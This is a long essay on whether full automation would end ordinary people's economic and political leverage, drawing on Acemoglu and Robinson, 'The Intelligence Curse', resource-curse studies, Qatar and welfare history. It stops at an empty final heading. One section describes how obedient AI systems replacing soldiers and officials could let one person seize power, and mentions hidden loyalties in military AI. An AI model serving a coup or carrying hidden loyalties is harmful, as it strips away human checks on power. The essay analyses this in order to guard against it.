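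In their model, the poor can seize the economy's capital, though the fighting destroys some of it. Suppose the economy produces 100, of which the poor receive 20. If a revolution destroyed half the economy, they would still have 50 to share, so they would gain by revolting. The elite can offer them money not to revolt, but the poor are only sometimes organised enough to be a threat, and once the danger passes the elite has no reason to keep paying. If the danger arises in one year out of ten, a promise of 25 a year is worth only about 2.5 a year on average. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because they can then set taxes even in years when they could not revolt.

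This means a frequent threat of revolt can make the vote less necessary. If the poor could revolt in nine years out of ten, the same promise would be worth about 22.5 a year, and they might accept it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on their correction, so the exact conditions are less settled than the general idea. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class helped extend the vote.

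The theory supports the leverage argument only indirectly, because the poor in the model get their power from the threat of revolution and never go on strike. Full automation might give them more reason to revolt. If the economy produced 1,000 and the poor received 10, a revolution that destroyed half of that output would leave them 500. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, add that the threat is greater when people have little to lose by revolting, as in a recession. Someone without a job has no wages to lose, though she could lose her basic income. So on this theory, automating work would weaken people's position only if it also made revolution hopeless.

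### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI that replaces workers to oil. Rentier states live on oil revenue or similar income and don't depend on taxing their citizens' work. The "resource curse" is the claim in political science that states rich in natural resources tend to govern worse or less democratically because they need their citizens less. Drago and Laine argue that AI would give governments and large firms everywhere the incentives of a rentier state. They call this the intelligence curse.

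According to *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful organisations care about ordinary people because they bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and because they affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. Silicon Valley firms gave their programmers free meals and laundry to keep rivals from hiring them. Governments likewise fund schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Once machines do the work, spending on such perks and on schools no longer brings a return.

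Governments would still collect taxes, but from companies. Corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of the revenue of OECD members (mostly rich countries) in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold when rich countries' budgets look more like those of the oil producers. They also expect competition between states to discourage generosity, because a state that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

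AI differs from oil as a source of wealth. A barrel of oil does much the same job every year, but an AI company has to keep spending or a competitor will overtake it, and competition may pass most of the gains on to customers. This affects who gets rich but matters less to the leverage argument, because a government could tax the gains wherever they ended up and still not need workers.

A more serious problem is that automation directly removes only the financial reason to care about people. People who bring in no money can still vote, and Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Norway governed its oil wealth well because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. So the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that votes would lose their power too.

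People might lose their leverage without ever using it, partly because they may lose their jobs at different times. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring junior office staff first, then dismiss the juniors they still have, and move gradually up the hierarchy until at most the executives are left. The junior staff can't achieve much by striking alone, and senior staff have little reason to join them while senior jobs look safe. By the time the senior staff want to strike, the juniors have already lost their jobs and can't strike with them.

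### A simple model of concession

A simple model shows how much the argument depends on self-interest. Suppose an elite is deciding whether to pay everyone else a transfer of T. If it refuses, unrest breaks out with probability p and the elite loses L, so its expected loss is p × L. It could also pay for repression to prevent the unrest. A purely selfish elite pays the transfer only if T is less than both p × L and the cost of repression.

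| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the transfer | 25 | 25 |
| Refuse and risk unrest | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Refuse and repress | 35 | 35 |
| Cheapest choice | Pay | Refuse and risk unrest |

In the model, unrest before automation hurts the elite mainly because people stop working. After automation, the machines keep running, so the elite loses little beyond minor property damage. The elite used to pay people because that cost less than unrest. It stops because this is no longer true, not because it has become crueller.

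If output grows tenfold, the elite's income rises from 250 to 2,500, and the transfer falls from 10% of its income to 1%. A selfish elite still won't pay, however rich it is, because paying costs 25 and refusing costs 2.5. But the difference of 22.5 falls from 9% of the elite's income to 0.9%, so an elite willing to give up 1% of its income for other people's sake would refuse in the poorer economy and pay in the richer one.

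Not everyone in the elite has to be generous, either. If a hundred people share the 2,500 equally, ten of them could fund the whole transfer by giving up a tenth of their incomes. Everyone outside the elite would then depend on those ten people and their heirs.

This optimistic result depends on a transfer of 25 still satisfying people when the economy is ten times as large. If they expect the same share of income as before, the transfer must rise to 250, and paying it takes as much goodwill as it did in the poorer economy.

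The model also assumes that unrest still costs only 5 after output has grown, but a richer economy has more for rioters to damage. If L also grew tenfold, to 50, the expected loss would be 25, the same as the transfer, and any further increase in the risk would give even a selfish elite a reason to pay. So the pessimistic argument works in a very rich society only if the elite can protect its growing wealth from everyone else.

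### Soldiers, police and officials

Suppose people can still do a great deal of damage, so that L is 60 again, but repression now costs 2 instead of 35. The elite represses them and pays them nothing. Automated force could therefore end people's leverage even if automated work had not.

Repression is difficult today partly because it takes many people, who may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce. People's reluctance to carry out unethical or illegal orders has been an important check on power throughout history. If AI systems that obeyed one person replaced these people, that person could seize or keep power with hardly any human support. He could also break a strike by giving the strikers' jobs to machines. Forethought is describing AI far more capable than any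 available when it published the report.

A small group of soldiers can have more leverage than a small group of workers. A government can wait out a strike by a tenth of its postmen, but if a tenth of the soldiers sent to clear a square refuse to fire, the rest may hesitate. Soldiers also have relatives in the crowd. This check on a ruler's power has failed many times, since armies have fired on crowds and carried out coups of their own, but a ruler can never be quite sure that his soldiers will obey.

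Machines wouldn't have to be this obedient. A military AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders might be harder to bribe or frighten than a young conscript. But somebody has to decide what it will refuse, and the leaders who buy it have reason to want it to obey them. The law may also be unclear when it matters most, for example when a president and a court disagree about who is in charge. Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, have outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These measures are meant to preserve the chance of refusal that soldiers provided.

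A country could also automate its farms, factories and offices but reserve the army and the senior civil service for people. This would protect everyone else better than letting one person command the machines. But it would leave a small group with a great deal of leverage, which they might use mainly for themselves. Any country that kept human soldiers would also worry about losing a war to one that had automated its army.

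Drago and Laine use the shift from bronze to iron weapons to show how technology can concentrate power or spread it. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Cheap AI drones that anyone could build would be more like iron, while AI weapons that depended on a few large data centres would be more like bronze. Drago and Laine expect states to benefit most, because AI would also help them find their opponents early. They add that a ruler who grants welfare under threat of revolt can return to repression once the threat has passed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites solved this problem by extending the vote.

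### Thin veneer, deep utopia, thick veneer

Whether a rich elite would have even 1% goodwill, and for how long, depends on why people in power behave decently now. Leicht distinguishes three views of why they do in *AI & Jobs*.

The thin veneer view explains nearly everything by leverage. It holds that democracy, welfare and charity cover up a balance of threats, and that powerful people will abandon all three once ordinary people have nothing left to threaten them with. Leicht notes how Marxist this sounds, and that Marx expected a revolution that repeatedly failed to come.

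Believers in the deep utopia think that people want to look after one another and have mostly lacked the means, so if there is enough for everyone, everyone will get some. Mechanize takes this position. The company launched in April 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Its founders have an obvious interest in believing that full automation will turn out well, but they also offer evidence.

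In their essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues point out that public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. Much of it goes to retired people, disabled people and parents of young children, whose work is least useful to employers. They also compare the end of work with the end of child labour. When machines had made families rich enough, they stopped sending their children to work, and societies then built schools and outlawed most of the work children had done. They calculate that if automation raised GDP tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay adults an average of more than $150,000 a year.

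They answer the fear that the rich would block this by arguing that the rich have less political power than people think. Governments already take large sums from the rich in progressive taxes and spend them on everyone else, and the rich would have stopped this long ago if they could.

Pensions are a problem for the thin veneer view. Retired people don't work or serve in the army, yet in many countries they receive more from the state than anyone else. Defenders of the view can reply that today's workers support pensions because they expect to draw them, so pensioners benefit from the leverage of people who still work. Similarly, parents in the nineteenth century had good reasons to educate their children, and employers wanted literate workers. The rich may leave taxes in place today because they still need everyone else. Wealth and the need for skilled workers rose together for most of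 the last century, so we can't tell from the trend in social spending which of them caused it. Under full automation, wealth would keep rising while the need for workers disappeared.

Leicht doesn't think leverage explains the whole trend. Welfare spending kept growing after countries replaced mass armies with smaller, more technical ones, which should have made it less dangerous to ignore ordinary people. But he doubts that machines would make a decent life as cheap as the optimists expect. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 should cost very little now, but nobody sells it, and people who want to live cheaply have to choose from the better, more expensive housing, food and medicine on offer.

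He favours the thick veneer view, on which values and institutions are more than a product of people's leverage but don't last for ever without it. Pensions would continue after full automation, because laws and habits change slowly. But people support welfare partly because they work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. A small class of owners might come to see the payments as charity to idle strangers once their children had grown up without ever meeting anyone with a job or fearing the loss of one. They would then cut the payments a little at a time and expect gratitude for what was left, and nobody would have the leverage to make them reverse the cuts.

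### Consumers, voters and norms

Barnett's critic on LessWrong asked who would buy the economy's output if nobody had wages. The question implies that people would keep some leverage as customers, because firms would need them to have money to spend. Leicht disagrees. Suppose the owner of an automated bakery pays $100 in tax, and people on a basic income spend that $100 on his bread. He gets his money back but has given away the bread. Without the tax, he could have used the same flour, machines and electricity to make something for himself or to trade with other owners. If his customers boycotted him, he would keep the ingredients for their bread, so the boycott would give them little leverage.

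Customers have leverage over a company's owner while they earn their money by doing something that he or his suppliers need. They also have some while production depends on a mass market, since a firm that spends a billion dollars developing a medicine wants millions of people to share the cost. If machines make development cheap, firms will have less reason to want many customers. Drago and Laine imagine an economy in which companies, states and a few rich individuals trade land, energy, computing and robots among themselves and sell hardly anything to anyone else. Such an economy may never exist, but if owners had plans as expensive as settling Mars, they wouldn't run out of things to buy.

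Votes are a better source of leverage. Under full automation, the median voter would live mainly on transfers, so a party that proposed to cut them would struggle to win an election. Voters might agree more than they do now, because a worker who wants lower taxes and a pensioner who wants a higher pension would both live on the same payment. A government could still divide them by paying some groups more than others.

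The harder question is why those in power would obey the result. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that an elite can't take the vote back. They defend this by saying that it is hard to exclude people who already have the vote and political parties, but France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after introducing universal male suffrage. In a stable democracy, a defeated president leaves office because he expects soldiers, judges and officials to obey his successor, and each of them expects the others to do so. This doesn't require voters to have jobs, so democracy could survive the automation of farms and offices much better than the replacement of its army and civil service with machines that obeyed the president.

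Even if voting continued, people would have fewer ways to influence a government between elections. A president who breaks his promises today may face a strike that closes the ports, and fear of that can matter as much as the next election. Without that threat, he would have to worry only about losing office at the next election and about any courts and newspapers he had not yet brought under control. Leicht doubts that strikes or boycotts could keep a government honest under full automation. He adds that the few who still mattered might not have much sympathy for protesters if they no longer thought everyone else contributed anything.

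Norms might still restrain people in power who faced no threat. Most politicians wouldn't let a harmless person starve to save a few hundred dollars, even if nobody would ever find out. Leicht cites the cuts to USAID, the American foreign aid agency, as a reason not to rely on this. The aid was a small expense for the richest country in history and reportedly did a lot of good.

The example also partly supports the optimists. The people who received American aid had no votes in the United States and could rarely threaten it, but the agency helped them for more than sixty years. Governments had strategic as well as charitable reasons for this, and voters may well feel more loyalty to their fellow citizens than to foreigners. When a government turned against the aid, however, the people who had depended on it could do almost nothing. The thick veneer view would lead us to expect roughly the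 same pattern at home.

### Keeping automation to the pace of institutions

Leicht doubts that technology is heading towards full automation, but thinks the possibility deserves attention because leading developers are planning for it. He proposes letting automation go no faster than institutions can adapt. Governments would examine plans to speed it up and sometimes obstruct them. They would also encourage human work where machines were improving most slowly, support tools that helped workers compete with full automation, and require a human in the process only where one added something. He doesn't want to halt AI research, because he expects great benefits from it and thinks a country that tried would face strong opposition at home and competition from abroad.

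Meanwhile, governments would prepare institutions for a society without much work. Current welfare systems mostly treat unemployment as a gap between jobs, share very little across borders, and give people no secure claim if their leverage disappears. Leicht thinks a solution should last, be global to some extent, and keep most people able to contribute something valuable. He admits that nobody has proposed anything close to this.

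The model helps explain why timing matters. While unrest would cost the elite 60, it prefers paying 25 to risking a fight, so people can demand a lasting arrangement as well as this year's payment. Once unrest would cost only 5, people have nothing to bargain with. A promise the elite makes out of fear will last only if breaking it would still cost more than keeping it. A law guaranteeing the transfer isn't enough if the elite controls the courts, the army and the machines.

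In another essay, Mechanize argued that companies will inevitably build AI agents that replace workers entirely, so the choice between automating jobs and assisting the people who do them is a false one. Drago replied that people can choose which technologies to develop first, and in *The Intelligence Curse* he and Laine call for AI that makes individuals more productive and stays under their control. A country that slowed automation by itself would risk losing business to others, but even a delay of a few years might give it enough time to pass laws and see whether they worked.

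A weakness of the proposal is that nobody knows how to measure the pace of institutions. A government could start by keeping people who can refuse its orders, such as soldiers and senior officials, until other safeguards had survived a real test, such as a change of government that the outgoing side bitterly opposed. Judging when a welfare system was ready would be much harder. If the thick veneer view is right, payments would arrive reliably in the early years, just as they would in a real deep utopia, and the difference might become clear only after people had lost the means to do anything about it.

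For this reason, Leicht thinks that even someone fairly hopeful about the deep utopia should act as if it might fail. But Mechanize hopes that automation will bring cures for chronic diseases and much longer lives, and some people would die waiting if caution delayed them. Leicht wants to avoid slowing AI progress itself wherever possible, but slowing the replacement of human workers could still delay some cures, because some of those workers are medical researchers.

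## How groups that were not needed have fared

Oil states are the closest historical comparison to a government that no longer needs its people's work. A small workforce can pump enough oil to pay for an army and a civil service. If rulers treat people well mainly because they need workers and taxpayers, countries with a lot of oil should be less democratic than similar countries without it. Political scientists have argued for 25 years about whether they are.

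### Oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil dependence by fuel exports as a share of GDP and rated democracy from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. Each additional standard deviation of oil dependence was associated with a loss of 0.49 points on the democracy scale over five years. He estimated that a country with fuel exports worth about 45% of GDP, such as Kuwait or Nigeria, would lose about 1.5 points.

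Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Ross points out that oil and minerals employ few people and earn large profits, most of which the state can take, while crops employ many people and the money goes mainly to private sellers. The leverage argument predicts this pattern, though the comparison can't show whether the workers or the money matters more.

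Ross tested three explanations for the effect of oil on democracy. The first is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. The second is that these rulers can afford larger security forces. The third is that oil may enrich a country without the social changes that usually come with growth and help bring about democracy. The tax explanation has critics. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but hadn't led people to press for democracy.

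The model also predicts that oil does less harm to democracy in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people discovers a field that yields $10 billion a year. The country loses 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its average income was $800 beforehand, but only 0.16 if its average income was $8,000. Full automation would make countries very rich, but that wealth might not protect their democracy. Most rich countries in Ross's data had become rich through the work of an educated population, so either their wealth or their need for workers could have protected their democracy.

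A more basic problem is that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea of a resource curse mainly by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy appeared to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

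Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that this part of the study had no comparison group. If every patient in a trial takes the same drug and most feel a little better after a year, the drug could still be harmful, because they might have recovered completely without it. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but after 1980 countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted as producers only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person a year, the difference was fivefold.

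Andersen and Ross also argued that 1800 was the wrong year to start from. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. For decades after that, a handful of Western companies took most of the profits. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. They cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries.

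Oil needed few workers before the 1970s too, but it seems to have harmed democracy only once rulers could fund their governments with the proceeds. So an industry that employs hardly anyone may do little political damage while its profits go elsewhere and the government still depends on taxing people's work. Under full automation, governments would depend on taxes from companies, much as those rulers depended on oil revenue after the 1970s.

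Oil's effect on democracy is hard to measure and probably modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that one standard deviation more oil income lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if they assume oil began to matter in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume 1984. They estimate that oil explains roughly 4.5% of the variation in democracy over time within the authoritarian oil states. They also think their models understate the effect, because oil helps dictatorships survive but has no effect on democracies on average.

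Smith and Waldner are more skeptical. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, they argue that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it largely disappears after correcting for survivorship bias. (Presumably some of these small states would not be separate countries without their oil, so similar places without oil are missing from the data.) Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic. Mexico and Indonesia both replaced long dictatorships with democracies, and Venezuela arguably funded decades of democracy with oil revenue.

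Most of the evidence still points to some harm. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varied considerably by region and by national institutions. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries past their peak year of production and reports that 15 years later their democracy scores were about nine percentage points above trend. Perhaps rulers had begun to need taxpayers again. People in an automated economy couldn't count on being needed again, because machines don't run out as an oilfield does.

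### Countries that were democratic first

The effect of oil wealth on democracy may depend most on the kind of government a country had when it became rich in oil, and averages across countries may hide this. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries one at a time. They compared each with a weighted average of countries without such oil discoveries, choosing the weights so that the average's earlier history resembled the country's. After the year in which a country's oil discoveries peaked, its level of democracy was on average 8% below that of its comparison. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change.

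Masi and Ricciuti think that rulers who expect fewer discoveries try to keep rivals away from the remaining oil, and that democratic institutions can stop them. Their study is therefore an indirect test of the leverage argument, because a country has often had oil for years by the time discoveries peak. But it suggests that existing institutions can restrain a government that has a new reason to ignore its people. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found something similar in 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014. Oil seemed to hinder democracy when they did not account for whether a country already had institutions that promoted it.

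Norway, the most famous example, had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a competent, fairly honest civil service long before it found oil. Its voters could therefore decide what to do with the money, and much of it went into a public investment fund. Ross saw no sign that oil had harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Norway's institutions didn't face a very severe test, though. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13% of GDP, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. Most Norwegians had jobs outside the oil industry, and the state taxed their pay. A Norwegian government that lost the support of its teachers and engineers would have been in serious trouble even with the oil. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a large new source of income while the government still needs their work and taxes.

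A country may not need Norway's institutions to avoid the resource curse. Guyana recently found an enormous amount of oil, and Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that its politics have not fundamentally changed in the way the curse would predict. However, the oil money there is still very new.

### Generous and ungenerous rulers

People would want more than democracy from those in charge. Someone who receives payments every month may not care much who sends them. Oil-rich dictators have differed enormously in how much they give their people.

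*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate was 263 in 1971 and still 109 in 2010, because the president's small circle kept the oil money and the state provided little except security.

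Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. They expect an oil-rich ruler to keep the money unless an organised movement with popular support tries to take over the central government, as one did in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. He then spends on health and schools so that fewer people will support the rebels. A brief riot isn't enough to make him do this, and he usually sends soldiers against separatists. Rulers without oil may be just as frightened, but they can't easily afford both welfare and a larger army.

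They tested this on countries around the world. In the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment in oil states came to be 15 percentage points higher than in oil states that faced no threat. Health care and education also became more equal, though the evidence on primary schooling was mixed.

These results count against the simplest version of the leverage argument, in which people have nothing to bargain with once nobody needs their work. Omanis got schools and clinics because they might have overthrown the sultan. But the results also suggest that rulers who face no threat usually give little, and that rich rulers who are threatened would rather pay for welfare than share power. Eibl and Hertog add that welfare tends to last once introduced, because cutting it gives opponents a cause to unite around. If automated police could break up every opposition movement early,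 rulers would have less reason to introduce welfare or keep funding it.

### Qatar's citizens and migrants

A Qatari who takes up falconry is about as close as anyone today to the life people imagine when they say "learn a hobby". Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) describes Qatar's citizens as among the wealthiest people in the world, but the emir holds all executive and legislative power, and political parties are illegal.

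Citizens do work, however. GLMM's *Qatar*, a table from a research programme on migration in the Gulf, breaks down the country's workforce in 2024.

| | Qataris | Non-Qataris |
|---|---|---|
| Government departments | 88,722 | 77,291 |
| Government companies | 15,828 | 64,274 |
| Private companies | 10,223 | 1,765,650 |
| Domestic work | 0 | 169,205 |
| Everything else | 12,704 | 36,609 |
| Total | 127,477 | 2,113,029 |

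Qataris make up less than 6% of the workforce, and about 82% of those in it work for the government or a company it owns. Some of these jobs may be closer to a way of sharing out the country's gas and oil money, though others are surely demanding. The government aims to raise the share of Qataris who are in the workforce from 54% to 58%, according to *Ministry of Labour Unveils National Strategy for Effective Workforce 2024-2030*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office.

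Qatari citizens have little say in how the country is run. In 2021 they voted for the first time for members of the Shura Council, an advisory assembly, and elected 30 of its 45 members. In November 2024 a referendum ended these elections and let the emir appoint every member. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry reported that nearly 91% of voters had approved, on a turnout of 84%. The ministry also ran the vote, so the figures may overstate people's enthusiasm.

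Some Qataris had good reasons to vote yes. International IDEA, an organisation that promotes democracy, recounts that the 2021 election excluded naturalised citizens, which led to arrests and social tension. The 2024 amendments allowed the emir to appoint any citizen to the council. Still, voters had used their formal right to vote in the referendum to give up their right to elect council members, and they would now need the emir's agreement to get it back.

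The migrants' position in Qatar is harder to square with the leverage argument, because the economy needs them most, yet they are treated far worse than citizens, whom it needs least. Migrants hold more than 99% of private-company jobs and all the domestic ones, so the economy would stop without them. Noncitizens are up to 90% of the population and have no political rights, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2024* (2024). Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes unpaid wages, dangerous conditions and unexplained deaths.

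Migrants have little leverage partly because employers need them as a group but can replace any one of them. A builder who strikes risks losing his job and his right to stay. Citizens don't face these risks, and the emir has reason to keep them content whatever they produce, because he relies on their loyalty in a country where foreigners greatly outnumber them.

Generosity to citizens also costs Qatar's ruler less because there are so few of them. If citizens are a tenth of the population, giving each of them $10,000 a year costs $1,000 per resident. A fully automated country would not need migrants, and everyone in it would want to be treated as Qatar treats its citizens. The country could probably afford this if machines produced enough. But Qatar has never had to be that generous to everyone who lives there, and it has shown no wish to be.

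### Why elites shared the vote

The history of the vote is evidence on whether powerful people share power only when they are afraid. As described earlier, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. But the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that part of the elite wanted a wider electorate for its own benefit.

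Suppose a town has £1,000 to spend, enough to pay for a sewer worth £15 to each inhabitant. If only 100 people can vote, a politician can win by dividing the money among 51 of them, because each gets almost £20 and prefers that to the sewer. If 1,000 people can vote, he would have to divide it among 501, who would get about £2 each, so he does better to promise the sewer. Each of the original 100 voters had roughly an even chance of getting the £20, which was worth about £10 to him on average. Once the vote is extended, he gets a sewer worth £15, so he gains from sharing the vote even if nobody threatens him.

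This explanation fits Victorian Britain fairly well, because its growing towns badly needed clean water and drains. It also gives some hope for an automated society, since it could hold even if the elite needed no one's labour. But the elite would still have to want things that a government provides for everyone at once. Cholera in a crowded city threatened the rich as well as the poor. Owners of machines might have less reason to care about public services if they could live apart and supply their own.

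Mass warfare is a third explanation for concessions to ordinary people. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who used it mainly to explain taxes on the rich, found that countries which raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than countries that stayed out. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think people accepted such rates as fair because the state was conscripting poor men to fight and could reasonably ask the rich to pay. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had depended on them.

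Automation would affect these causes of reform differently. It would make mass armies unnecessary, so the argument from shared sacrifice would have little force. The elite would still fear revolution as long as people could revolt. The elite's own interest in public services could last longest, but only for services the rich couldn't get more cheaply by themselves. More than one of these causes probably mattered in most countries. Britain, for example, extended the vote several times over a century, perhaps for different reasons each time.

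The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that rulers built mass schooling largely to teach obedience, especially after internal conflict had frightened them, though employers also need workers who can read. She found that in many countries most children were already in primary school before democracy arrived, and that democracy on average did little to raise enrollment. Eibl and Hertog cite her work as evidence that schooling can make people comply with a government even if they don't become loyal to it.

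People who make the leverage argument often say that governments fund schools because educated workers pay more tax. Paglayan's finding weakens this example, because kings who cared little about productivity funded schools too. The finding is little comfort, though, since those kings still thought disobedient subjects were dangerous. If machines protected a government from rebellion, it might not teach anyone, or it might keep teaching obedience out of habit.

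### Pensioners, children, disabled people and recipients of aid

Pensioners have fared best among the groups with little work to withhold. They can't go on strike, but they vote, and politicians in rich countries are reluctant to cut their pensions. Optimists point to pensioners when they cite the long rise in public social spending in developed countries.

Part of that rise comes from growth in the number of people receiving the money. Suppose 5% of a population are pensioners and each receives half the average income. Pensions then cost 2.5% of national income. If pensioners grow to 20% of the population and each still receives half the average, the cost rises to 10%. An ageing country can therefore spend a steadily rising share of its income on pensions without treating any pensioner better. Ageing also gives pensioners more votes, which makes the spending harder to cut.

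Pensioners also have the support of workers who expect a pension themselves, or whose parents would otherwise need their help. Under full automation, everybody would be in the pensioners' position and there would be no workers to back them, so they would have to rely on their votes alone.

Children have neither jobs nor votes, yet states pay for their schools and clinics. Their parents do vote, and governments expect the children to work and pay tax one day. Automation would remove that expectation, but parents would presumably go on voting for good schools if elections still mattered.

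Disabled people who can't work have fared very differently under different governments. Today's democracies generally give them an income and legal rights, though often grudgingly. Nazi Germany murdered at least 200,000 people with disabilities and mental illnesses, and its propaganda described them as a burden on productive citizens. Unrest among the victims' families and a bishop's public sermons helped persuade Hitler to officially stop the gassings in August 1941, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other means. Families gave the victims some protection, but without courts or elections it was far from enough.

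Recipients of foreign aid usually have no relatives among the voters who pay for it. In March 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. The need for savings doesn't explain this choice by itself, because foreign aid had made up about 1% of federal spending. Social Security, which mainly pays pensions, made up more than a fifth, and the president had promised not to cut it.

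Because of the aid cuts, Leicht doubts that payments would be safe under full automation just because they would cost the owners so little, and the pensions make his case stronger. Pensioners kept an expensive programme because they could punish anyone who cut it, while people abroad lost a cheap one. Recipients of a basic income would be more like pensioners as long as they could vote and governments obeyed the result, but closer to the people who relied on USAID if they lost that power.

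### The people who were still needed

In each of these cases, somebody's work was still necessary, even if the group in question did little of it.

| Case | People whose work mattered less | People whose work was still necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Oil dictatorships | Most citizens | Oil workers, soldiers and officials |
| Norway | Hardly anyone | Most adults, who had jobs and paid tax |
| Qatar | Most citizens | About two million migrants |
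| Pensions | Retired people | Working taxpayers, often their own children |
| Foreign aid | Recipients abroad | Workers in the donor country |

People whose work mattered less could get help from others whose work was still needed, as parents do when their children vote to protect their pensions. Those other workers could also be the reason a privileged group lived well, as in Qatar. Full automation would leave no such workers in either case. It would also end a present problem, because nobody would have to do badly paid work to support comfortable citizens.

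The strongest lesson from the oil states is that it matters whether good institutions or oil money came first. Countries that already had working elections, courts and a free press usually kept them after becoming rich in oil, while rulers who got the money first seldom gave up power voluntarily. This is a reason to settle who controls the income from machines before most people lose their jobs. But the oil states don't show that good institutions would be enough under automation, because the governments they restrained still needed people to collect taxes, fight wars and keep basic services running.

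Iran shows how much difference a few workers can make. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who explained the 1979 revolution partly by the Shah's reliance on oil. He had not ruled in alliance with any independent social class, so he had few allies when he needed them. In 1978 oil workers went on strike and cut off much of his income, and he left the country in January 1979. Most Iranians had little economic leverage over a ruler who lived on oil, but the relatively few who produced it had a great deal, and they used it to support the protesters. If machines had run the oilfields, the Shah would have kept his income, though he would still have faced enormous crowds and an army that might not fire on them.

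## Whether ownership and transfers can replace wages

People whose work nobody needs can live on what they own or on transfers from others. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners of capital receive 40. Automation then doubles output to 200 and cuts the labour share to 5%. Wages fall to 10, and capital income rises to 190. To get back to 60, workers need a transfer of 50, about 26% of capital income. After paying it, the owners still have 140, three and a half times what they had before.

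| | Output stays at 100 | Output doubles to 200 | Output rises to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, at a labour share of 5% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Transfer that restores workers' old income of 60 | 55 | 50 | 10 |
| The same, as a share of capital income | 58% | 26% | 1% |
| Transfer that restores workers' old 60% share of output | 55 | 110 | 550 |
| The same, as a share of capital income | 58% | 58% | 58% |

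As in the earlier model of an elite deciding whether to pay, growth makes it cheap to restore people's old standard of living, but not their old share of output. The true cost would be somewhat higher than the table shows, because owners have to replace machines that wear out or go out of date. If that took 60 of the 190, the transfer of 50 would be about 38% of the remaining 130. That is a large share, but the transfer is still only a quarter of total output, and some rich countries already spend a larger share of theirs on pensions, health and welfare.

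A society that could automate nearly all work could probably afford to replace people's wages. It would be harder to ensure that people could enforce their claim to that income every year, even when the owners would rather not pay.

### Wealth on the day machines take over

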